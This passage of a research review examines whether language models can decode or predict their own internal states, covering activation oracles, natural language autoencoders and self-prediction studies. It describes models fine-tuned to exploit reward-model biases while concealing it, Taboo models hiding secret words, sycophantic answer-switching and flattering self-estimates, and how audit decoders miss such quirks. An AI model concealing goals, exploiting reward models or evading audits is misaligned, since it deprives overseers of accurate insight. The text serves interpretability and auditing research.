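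The researchers conclude that decoding may depend more on overlapping knowledge than on faithful reading of the activation. In the first experiment, though, the decoder had learned the set of possible answers but not the facts about the test people. A random guess among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time, and if some answers were more common, favouring them could raise that. So knowing the possible answers may have improved the decoder's guesses without helping it read the activations.

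### What a linear probe can show

A probe has no knowledge of the world, and the fantasy facts were assigned to names arbitrarily, so a probe that reliably predicts these facts for new people must be getting the information from the activations. Probes are therefore a useful check on whether the activations contain anything for a decoder to read.

The probe gives only weak evidence that the activations contain the facts. Its average of 0.25 is above the 0.10 expected from random guessing among ten equally common answers, but with 40 test people the standard error is about 0.07. The probe may also have learned which answers are common. Running it on the ignorant target would show how much of its score comes from guessing. If it still scored 0.25, there would be no sign that the activations contained the facts.

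A low probe score is also hard to interpret. The researchers trained the probe, a classifier, on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers per activation, and the target's own knowledge was incomplete. The target recalled only about 20% of the countries, so no method could have scored much higher than the probe's 0.18 on that attribute.

When a probe succeeds and the decoder fails, the decoder is not reporting information that must be available. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds cases where a probe can detect a concept inside the decoder itself, but the decoder doesn't name it. When the two score the same, as they do here, the decoder could be reading the activation as well as the probe does, or it could be guessing and scoring just as well.

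### The reply from activation oracles

The PersonaQA decoder was trained only on LatentQA's narrow data, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on a much broader mix. In about 600,000 of their examples, the decoder has to produce the words near an activation. In another 336,000 it answers yes-or-no questions, and in 64,000 it answers LatentQA's questions about an assistant's instructions. The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model's layers, and the decoder receives from one to dozens of vectors.

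They tested the oracles on the shuffled version of PersonaQA, which they recreated because the original wasn't public. Their recreation has 100 people and 50,000 biographies and interviews. They chose the shuffled version because stereotypes don't help the decoder guess the answers, but the answers are still words it knows. Each oracle was trained only on the original model. It then received activations from a copy of that model that had learned the shuffled facts, and the oracle had to answer open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

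On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but there the broader training made no clear difference. The oracle hadn't learned the shuffled facts, so its correct answers had to come from the activations or from luck. If the untrained decoder's 5% is the rate of lucky answers, the earlier formula gives

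$$r = \frac{0.14 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 0.09$$

so the oracles read about one answer in eleven. The true figure could be lower, because a trained oracle has learned to give short, plausible answers and is probably a better guesser. Shuffling preserves how common each answer is, so a decoder that always replied "football" would get some of the sports right. Activations from the original model, with the same names and questions, would give a better estimate of luck.

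The low scores may also reflect how the fine-tuned target models store the facts. These models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that knowledge this brittle may not be well represented in the activations.

Their evidence is stronger in a game of Taboo. Earlier researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Given activations from a prompt that doesn't mention the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. The oracle is a copy of the original Gemma, which has no information about which word belongs to which version, so a decoder relying on its own knowledge could not get these results. Bauer and colleagues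 report 46.6% on this task with a single activation. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the 19% of cases where at least eight agreed, 94% of the remaining answers were correct.

So decoders can read some facts they don't already know, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular answer comes from the target. In a summary published by Anthropic, the oracles' creators acknowledge that an explanation may reflect the oracle's understanding more than the target's. They imagine a target that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. The oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's belief.

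### The same words in a different context

Much of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, so it should be good at reconstructing the text and answering from that, which later work calls text inversion. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) looked for cases where this wouldn't help. They gave Qwen3-32B complete problems and problems missing a necessary detail, such as one that gave a swimming pool's area but not its dimensions. They took 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, like "No, because it's a", that occurred with both kinds of problem. The words were identical, but the model had processed different problems before them.

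The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing detail. This suggests that it relied on the words. But the target may not have detected the gap either, or may not have represented it on those tokens. A successful probe on the same activations would have ruled out both possibilities.

Shared knowledge was also a problem in a test with Qwen models, which have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but often avoid discussing them. An oracle made from Qwen can reveal what the target is withholding, but it may not be getting this information from the target's activations. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received only the transcript did about as well, and on some prompts the oracle revealed more without any activations than with them. The oracle's training seems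 to have loosened its own censorship, so that it reported facts it already knew. The test had only three sensitive prompts, but self-decoding looks most impressive in cases like this, where it is also hardest to verify.

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve oracles by changing the training questions. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle was trained to answer them from the first half's activations. The new questions, together with other changes, raised the oracle's score on their set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also report a significant improvement on one test in the set that, too, uses identical words from different contexts.

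They also dispute part of the negative evidence. Oracles made from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides what they can detect. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle was right only half the time, no better than guessing. But in 83% of pairs, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the flattering example than for the honest one. Even so, the oracles they trained on narrow tasks regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that none of the interpretability techniques they tried helped an agent predict how a model would respond to edited prompts.

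Another recent method rewards a decoder for what its description preserves. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair a decoder with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the decoder's description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured whether such descriptions contain information about the particular text. A separate model answers a question from the right description, and then from the description of a similar text with a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". The score is

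$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{right description})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{similar text's description})}$$

A description that only mentions someone lending a book scores zero. If the right description raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. In the experiments, scores rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 before this training to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates, so the descriptions carried specific information from the activations. The decoder also made up a great deal. In four autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Some unsupported claims could still describe the target's internal state, but many are plainly wrong, such as invented names for a musician whose real name was in the text.

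### Controls for shared knowledge

These experiments suggest several checks. The last column shows what would happen if the decoder answered from its own knowledge.

| Control | What the researchers change | Result if the decoder uses its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Provide the input text in place of the activations | The score hardly changes |
| No activation | Ask the same question without activations | The score stays above chance |
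| Same words, different context | Change only what the target processed earlier | The answers stay the same |
| Ignorant target | Use activations from a model that never learned the facts | The score hardly changes |
| Conflicting facts | Ask about facts on which target and decoder disagree | The answers match the decoder's version |
| Linear probe | Train a simple classifier on the same activations | The probe finds the target's fact, but the decoder reports its own |

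*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends adopting the no-activation test and tasks that resist text inversion as standard. Withholding the activation was also the most informative control in the patching experiment. To get facts on which the decoder and target conflict, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest planting them by fine-tuning, using events that only one model is recent enough to know about, or collecting questions that the two models already answer differently. If the decoder switches from its own answer to the target's when it receives the activation, it is probably reading the target's knowledge.

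A comparison between self-decoding and cross-decoding needs these controls for both decoders, because a copy of the model and a different model start with different values of *k*. One way to equalise these values is to use facts that neither decoder has learned. Researchers could plant shuffled facts in a copy of Llama, then decode the modified copy's activations with the original Llama and with Qwen, using a well-trained translation layer for Qwen. Shared knowledge of the planted facts then couldn't favour Llama. Decoding activations from the unmodified Llama would show how often each decoder guesses correctly, and swapping the two models' roles would again control for general decoding skill.

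The drawback is that the original Llama is then only a close relative of the target. A decoder that starts from the fine-tuned target would also know the planted facts. To compare that decoder fairly with Qwen, researchers would have to teach Qwen the same facts and check that it recalls them equally well. Both decoders could then answer many questions without reading the target's answer, so researchers would learn little if the two scored the same. It would be more interesting if the decoder that started from the target scored higher, provided that its advantage disappeared when the activations came from a target that had never learned the facts.

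## Can a model miss what is unusual about itself?

Fine-tuning can give a model a hidden motive, an odd preference or a secret word, and people who audit models want a decoder that finds such changes. The decoder can start from the altered model, from the original model before fine-tuning, or from another model fine-tuned from the same original. In two small studies from 2026, decoders that started from the altered model were the worst at finding the change. If models had self-knowledge, these decoders should have been the best, because the change is what distinguishes the altered model from the others.

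### Oracles built from a quirky model

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles only on the original model's activations, and they considered the lack of training on fine-tuned versions a handicap. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues suspected that this omission is part of why the oracles work.

They tested the idea on OLMo-2 models with about a billion parameters. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) had trained these models to have harmless quirks for *The Model Organism Lottery*. The ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the MilitarySubmarine models mention submarines whenever the topic is military. Each quirk comes in seven versions. Six were trained on example conversations, documents that mention the quirk in passing, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, Szablewski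 and colleagues built the quirk into the model's original training on preferred answers. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk show it about equally often.

Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from an ItalianFood model, one from a MilitarySubmarine model and one from a clean OLMo-2 model. They gave each oracle activations from both families, taken while the models processed prompts unrelated to either quirk. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk read the oracle's answers and guessed what was unusual about the target model. Another model then judged the guess.

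The ItalianFood oracle detected the preference for Italian food consistently less often than the other two oracles did, while the MilitarySubmarine oracle did about as well as the clean one. For the submarine quirk, the MilitarySubmarine oracle did worst and the ItalianFood oracle did about as well as the clean one. Each quirky oracle was therefore worse at detecting its own quirk, which can't be explained by quirky models being bad decoders in general or by one quirk being harder to find. The weakness also isn't specific to one set of weights, because it appeared even with target models that had learned the quirk by a different method.

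The researchers also built a separate oracle from each of the Taboo models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT. These oracles were much worse at naming their own model's secret word than an oracle built from the original Gemma. They also tended to do worse than that oracle on Taboo models with other secret words, perhaps because all these models conceal a secret word.

The OLMo-2 experiment has only one oracle per quirk, so chance in training could explain some of the difference. Clean oracles aren't a very consistent baseline either. Szablewski and colleagues found that they identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 11% when it had been part of the original training.

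In half of the tests, the oracle received the difference between the target's activations and those of the model the researchers built the oracle from. If both models have the quirk, the subtraction may remove much of it. The tests without subtraction are therefore better evidence, and the quirky oracles did worse in those too. But in all the tests, a quirky oracle got both its starting weights and its training activations from a quirky model, so the results don't show which of the two causes the blind spot.

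### Same secret, different secret

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* comes closer to separating them. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative versions give hints without saying the word, while strict versions refuse attempts to extract it. The researchers trained half of the models only on the game and half on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversations.

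The researchers then trained oracles on activations from these models, and another on activations from the original Qwen. According to the appendix, the oracles all start from the original Qwen3-8B, learn from the same questions, and differ only in the source of the activations they are trained on. The main text is less clear. If the appendix is right, the starting weights can't explain any difference between the oracles.

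At test time, each oracle received activations from a target's reply and had to name the secret word. The table shows the percentage of the time it succeeded, averaged over the five words, for cooperative targets trained only on the game.

| What the target is doing | Oracle trained on the original | Oracle trained on a model with a different word | Oracle trained on a model with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
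| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Answering a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed reply, such as "I understand." | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper presents 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over all five kinds of prompt, but its detailed results match these figures only for hints. Three other metrics show the same pattern. In one, Claude Sonnet judges whether the answer is at least a close clue, such as "tree" for "leaf", and the scores are 99%, 86% and 51%. The other two are the probability that the oracle gives to the secret word and the word's rank among all possible tokens.

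Training an oracle on any secret-keeping model makes it worse. Training it on one with the same secret word makes it worse still, and this seems to be a separate loss. On hints, the first loss is 23 points and the second is 36. When the target gives a fixed reply, the first loss accounts for nearly all of the decline.

The loss specific to the word is much smaller in the other models. The three oracles scored 78%, 73% and 66% on hints when half of the target's training data was ordinary conversation, compared with 44%, 39% and 37% for strict targets trained only on the game. So the large blind spot depends on unusually narrow fine-tuning.

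In the main comparison, an oracle and the model it reads usually share a secret word only when they are the same model. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of the model, the researchers trained a new model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". On this model's hints, the oracle trained on the original Qwen gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. Compared with that oracle, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" an 82% lower probability and "moon" only a 25% lower one. The moon oracle gave "moon" a 55% lower probability and "leaf" a slightly higher one. All three oracles received the same activations, so this is good evidence that the blind spot is for the word itself.

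The oracles may still detect the word internally. A linear probe on the leaf oracle's activations on hints identified which of the five words was hidden with 93% accuracy, about the same as for the oracle trained on the original model. But the probe was trained and tested on activations from the same ten targets, so it may have identified the targets from other traces of their fine-tuning.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the oracle's training is responsible. When the researchers removed the training updates from layers 18 to 23 of each oracle, the probability of its own secret word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They had only 20 hints per word, though. They also didn't try the same intervention with other words, so some of the gain could come from undoing the general damage.

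The study covers only one base model, five words and one training run per oracle. The words are also part of a game, and a real hidden goal might leave very different traces.

### How an oracle could learn to ignore a quirk

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they describe as an intuition and not a precise account. Suppose that an activation on a prompt *x* is the sum of three parts:

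$$h(x) = \mu + c(x) + q(x)$$

Here μ is the model's average activation, *c(x)* reflects the content of the prompt, and *q(x)* is the trace of the quirk. An oracle's training questions are about the content, so the right answers depend only on *c(x)*. If the activations come from a quirky model, *q(x)* is present throughout training and any answer that mentions the quirk counts as wrong, so the oracle learns to ignore *q(x)*. An oracle trained on a clean model never encounters *q(x)*, so nothing teaches it to ignore *q(x)*.

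Suppose each of the two oracles decides whether a text is about Italy from a single number in the activation. In the clean model, this number is 0 for ordinary texts and 4 for texts about Italy, so the oracle trained on that model learns a threshold of about 2. The quirk adds 3 to the number for every text. The oracle trained on the quirky model therefore gets 3 for ordinary texts and 7 for texts about Italy, and learns a threshold of about 5.

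Both oracles now receive an activation of 3, which the quirky model produces on an ordinary text. The clean oracle wrongly answers that the text is about Italy, and this mistake reveals the quirk. The quirky oracle correctly answers that the text isn't about Italy, so the auditor learns nothing about the quirk.

If this is right, the blind spot should be largest when the quirk leaves a trace in the model's activations even on unrelated texts, since those make up most of an oracle's training. Measurements in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* mostly support this. The researchers subtracted the original Qwen's average activation on unrelated questions from that of each fine-tuned model, then used the model's output layer to rank its roughly 152,000 tokens by how strongly the difference pointed to them. For cooperative models trained only on the game, "moon", "wave", "leaf" and "flag"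 ranked between 352nd and 3,770th. For those trained partly on ordinary conversation, where the blind spot is much smaller, every secret word ranked about 8,000th or lower. The exception is "book", which ranked only about 47,000th in the first group even though its blind spot is as large as the others.

The decoder's starting weights could be a second cause of blind spots. If the decoder starts as a copy of the quirky model, a slight preference for Italian food is part of how it normally works, so it may not mention that preference. A copy of a Taboo model has also been trained not to say the secret word, and might avoid it as a decoder too. The Qwen experiment suggests that training on the altered activations is enough to cause a blind spot, even without these effects. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, researchers would need to start a decoder from the quirky model and train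 it only on the clean model's activations.

These results count against a simple version of the privileged access hypothesis, because the ancestor's decoder did better on the quirk, which the target has and the ancestor lacks. But they don't show that the altered model lacks information about its quirk. The oracles' training never rewarded them for reporting it and, if this explanation is right, taught them not to.

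### Natural language autoencoders start from the target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of a natural language autoencoder, the decoder and the model that rebuilds the activation, as copies of the target. With plain copies, the decoder produced nonsense, so they first fine-tune both halves on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the target's input text. After this, the rebuilt activations typically capture 30% to 40% of the variation in the originals, and the main training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

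In one test, the autoencoder started from a model with a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

As training went on, a decoder built from this target mentioned reward-model bias more often in its descriptions and sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the texts used to train the autoencoder didn't include the invented documents. By the argument about oracles, the decoder should have missed this motive. An automated auditor that could talk to the target and read these descriptions found the root cause of the target's behaviour without access to the target's training data.

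The different training goal may explain this. An oracle's training doesn't penalize it for ignoring a quirk that never affects the right answer. The autoencoder's decoder is rewarded for any detail that helps to rebuild the activation, so leaving out a quirk lowers its reward if the quirk's strength varies from one activation to another. If the quirk were equally strong everywhere, the rebuilding model could learn to add it every time, and the description wouldn't need to mention it. The references to reward-model bias appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which suggests that the quirk's strength does vary.

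Starting the decoder from the target may also have helped. The study exists only in documents the target was trained on, so a decoder started from a clean ancestor would have had difficulty naming it. But a decoder started from the target could have produced the name from its own weights rather than from the activations. This might not matter to an auditor, because the information is true of the target either way. To be evidence of self-decoding, the result needs a control in which the same decoder receives activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5.

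Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't compare this decoder with one that started from a clean model. For Anthropic's most capable models, they usually start from an earlier snapshot of the target. They report good transfer between fine-tuned versions, but add that they "did not study this carefully". So the method's success doesn't show that the target itself is the best starting point.

### Choosing a decoder for an audit

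A copy of the target shares its coordinates and knowledge, but it can learn to ignore what is unusual about the target's activations when it is trained on them. A clean ancestor of the target still shares most of those coordinates and that knowledge. In the feature experiments, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Gemma did at least as well as an exact copy.

Autoencoders trained on one model also work fairly well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied published autoencoders for four models to such versions without retraining. The quality of the rebuilt activations fell noticeably only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers also subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and had the decoder describe the difference. It named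 the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the Taboo model didn't have to write anything.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar approach and notes that training a new decoder for every fine-tuned copy would take more resources than the audit. In its test, three Taboo models fine-tuned from the same base model processed the same text. The decoder gave a different answer for each, so it must have used information in the activations beyond the words of the text.

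When a quirk comes from a known round of fine-tuning, the model from just before that round is therefore the best starting point on present evidence. A sibling can also work, as the MilitarySubmarine oracle did for Italian food, but the Taboo results suggest avoiding one trained to behave similarly.

Often there is no earlier version of the model without the quirk, because a quirk may arise during the first stage of training or build up gradually over several stages. In *surrogate base model for mechanistic interpretability*, a funding request on the website Manifund, Fornasiere proposes creating a clean reference by making the quirky model unlearn a broad range of behaviour. This might fail if the quirk is too well hidden to be removed, or if the model loses so much else that the quirk no longer stands out. The proposal has no results yet.

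Using an unrelated decoder might help, since it wouldn't inherit the quirk in its weights, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found self-decoding and cross-decoding largely comparable. But if its translation layer is trained on the quirky model's activations, it could still learn to leave out the quirk, as the Qwen oracles seem to have done. Training it on activations from several models with different histories might reduce this risk.

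Auditors who have only the target to start from shouldn't treat a decoder's failure to report a problem as evidence that there is none, and they can't rely on its confidence either. On hints from the leaf model, the leaf oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 86%, but gave "leaf" only 28%. Auditors could test their approach by planting a known quirk in a copy of the target, building a decoder from that copy in the usual way, and checking whether the decoder reports the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest planting it by several methods, since a quirk that is easy to find after one kind of training can be nearly invisible after another.

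## Do models predict their own behaviour better than other models do?

Auditors often want to know what a model will do, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask it. Introspection research has tested this by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. Li, Guo and colleagues later applied the same kind of comparison to activations. As in the hint task, the models receive only text, so shared coordinates can't explain a model's advantage in predicting itself. The advantage can come from real self-knowledge or from knowledge and habits that the other model doesn't share.

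Models trained to predict short properties of their own answers have been clearly more accurate than other models predicting the same answers, but this advantage shrinks or disappears on broader questions about behaviour.

### Predicting one's own answer

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and other models predicted their own outputs moderately well without special training. But when two rules applied equally well to a task, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use.

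Binder and colleagues ran Llama-3-70B on many prompts and recorded properties of its outputs, such as the second character. If a prompt lists "Nile, Amazon, Danube" and asks for the next river, and Llama writes "Rhine", the second character is "h". They then fine-tuned Llama itself (self-trained) and GPT-4o (cross-trained) to predict these properties from a description of the prompt, and tested both on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data.

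Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's, so a difference in general skill can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap.

Both models had learned from the same examples, so Llama's extra 17 points must come from something the examples didn't contain. Self-simulation would explain this gap, and also why a model's predictions shifted towards its new behaviour after further training. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this kind of simulation would be privileged access, but they don't accept that it requires a model to monitor its internal states.

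The advantage had limits. For some properties of longer responses, self-trained models did no better than a rule that always guesses the most common value. Binder and colleagues point out that this failure would be expected if models predict their behaviour by simulating themselves, because a model probably can't work out a long response internally before it starts to reply. GPT-3.5 showed no advantage. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would influence their own answers. Self-trained and cross-trained scores were within two points of each other, at about 75%. The training also didn't clearly help on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances.

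### Every model resembles itself

Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data, size and design, so Llama's predictions could fit Llama better than GPT-4o's do simply because they reflect how Llama tends to respond. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore tests whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model. It uses 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some are unrelated, some belong to the same family, and some differ only in their random seed.

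They chose a subject on which a model's internal state is easy to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference between two sentences is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If a model gives "The keys are here" 20 times the probability of "The keys is here", ΔDirect is log 20, or about 3.0. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, limiting the reply to "1" or "2". They presented the sentences in both orders and averaged the log odds to get ΔMeta. If the odds for "The keys are here" are 9 to 1 in one order and 4 to 1 in the other, ΔMeta is (2.2 + 1.4)/2 = 1.8.

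A model that can introspect should have ΔMeta scores that follow its own ΔDirect scores more closely than those of any other model. For every pair of models *A* and *B*, including each model paired with itself, the researchers correlated *A*'s ΔMeta with *B*'s ΔDirect across 294 pairs of sentences. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$r(\text{Meta}_A, \text{Direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, r(\text{Direct}_A, \text{Direct}_B) + \gamma_{AB}$$

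The β₁ term accounts for how similar the two models' probabilities are. The γ term depends on how the models are related and is zero when *A* and *B* are the same. If models had special access to their own probabilities, γ would be negative for all other pairs.

Similarity had a clear effect (β₁ = 0.10), but γ was +0.05 both for unrelated models and for models of the same family, so models predicted themselves slightly less well than their similarity to themselves would suggest. For models that differed only in their seed, and for base models paired with their instruction-tuned versions, γ was not significantly different from zero. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. That experiment included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where models can't agree just because both are right.

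The regression assumes the effect of similarity is linear. A model's similarity to itself is exactly 1, at the end of the line, so if the relationship flattens out there, the regression could hide a real self-advantage. The comparison with seed variants avoids this problem because those models are almost as similar to the target as it is to itself. But only the OLMo-2 models came with several seeds.

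A bigger limitation is that a model's answers correlated only weakly with its own probabilities. On the grammar task, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, although both the answers and the probabilities usually favoured the right sentence. Song and colleagues conclude that a model uses different knowledge to answer questions about grammar than to write sentences. Their result shows that a model predicting itself better than one dissimilar model does is weak evidence of introspection. They did not train any model to report its probabilities, so the result doesn't rule out that training could create the connection.

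### Guessing the temperature

The next test concerned a setting that influences a model's output. To choose each token, a language model computes a score *z* for every candidate, and the sampling temperature *T* determines how strongly the choice favours high scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates' scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

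Comşa and Shanahan asked Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They treated one correct report as an example of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with two GPT models and two newer Gemini models, and varied the prompt as well as the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting, so they seem to have judged by the style of the sentence.

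In a second study, the researchers gave each sentence and its prompt to all four models. The model that had written a sentence was no better at judging its temperature than the others were. Accuracy did not exceed chance in any condition, so the equal scores are weak evidence about which model has better access. It is also odd to expect a model to know its temperature, since temperature affects the choice of token only after the network has computed its scores. A model could in principle notice that it had written words it considered unlikely, and another model would have less accurate information about that, but none of the four appears to have used this clue.

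### Natural behaviour and edited prompts

The tests so far use artificial tasks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

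Each investigation produces claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the agent selected as worth trying. A predictor reads the original prompt and the target's response, then answers yes or no.

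To test for privileged access, the researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. Each of the four training sets had 23,944 examples. The test sets had 1,497 claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. The model trained on claims about itself did not beat the other model in either case.

With this many test claims, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a lead of one or two points but probably not one of five. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts without any training on the target, and none of the four trained models clearly outperformed it either. So most of what the trained models learned was probably general knowledge about how language models react to prompts.

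Karvonen, Ong and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from the planted-hint experiment, where the copy did have an advantage with the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can benefit from any inside information. A model learns these habits quickly on a narrow task, but 24,000 examples may be too few for such varied behaviour. If so, a self-advantage should appear with more data. They also tried keeping the model's ordinary behaviour steady during training, in case the self-trained model had drifted from the behaviour it was learning to predict, but this didn't improve its predictions.

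*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent own-model advantage among fine-tuned models. It notes that when training on another model's data works just as well, the task may be learnable from general patterns.

### Does a model know its own tendencies?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about their tendencies across many situations. One of their nine evaluations measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each exam subject. A model with self-knowledge should be able to predict the subjects where it does this most. The researchers compared the estimates of 12 models, including frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with their measured rates. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation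 with the target model's behaviour, where 1 is perfect.

| What the models receive | Target's estimates for itself | Target's estimates for AI agents in general | Average of other models' estimates for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models' predictions were no more accurate when the question was about their own behaviour. The last column slightly overstates how well other models predict, because averaging many estimates removes some of the noise. In a more even comparison, each model's estimates had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Frontier models' predictions were no more specific to themselves than those of smaller models.

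One might object that there is nothing to know if all models behave alike. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour the other models fail to predict:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the target's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 44%. The share was about 4% on the test of general capability, where models find the same subjects hard, but up to about 97% on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. In those tests, however, the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so their predictions may have been poor because the rest was hard to forecast.

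The estimates may reflect a little self-knowledge. When models had the exact questions, their estimates added slightly to what the other models' behaviour already predicted, with a partial correlation of 0.12. But a model could achieve this just by reading the questions differently from the other models. The more noticeable effect of asking models about themselves was that their estimates were flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rates about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

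Models still didn't predict their own behaviour better than an outside model did when both had records of past behaviour. When models saw their own measured rates in other situations, the correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records.

### Explanations that help an observer

One recent study does report a consistent self-advantage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps someone else predict its next answer. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, which is another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

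$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. This is 36% of the possible improvement, a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG). The full study covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics.

Any sensible explanation might help observers, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

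| Family of the target | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

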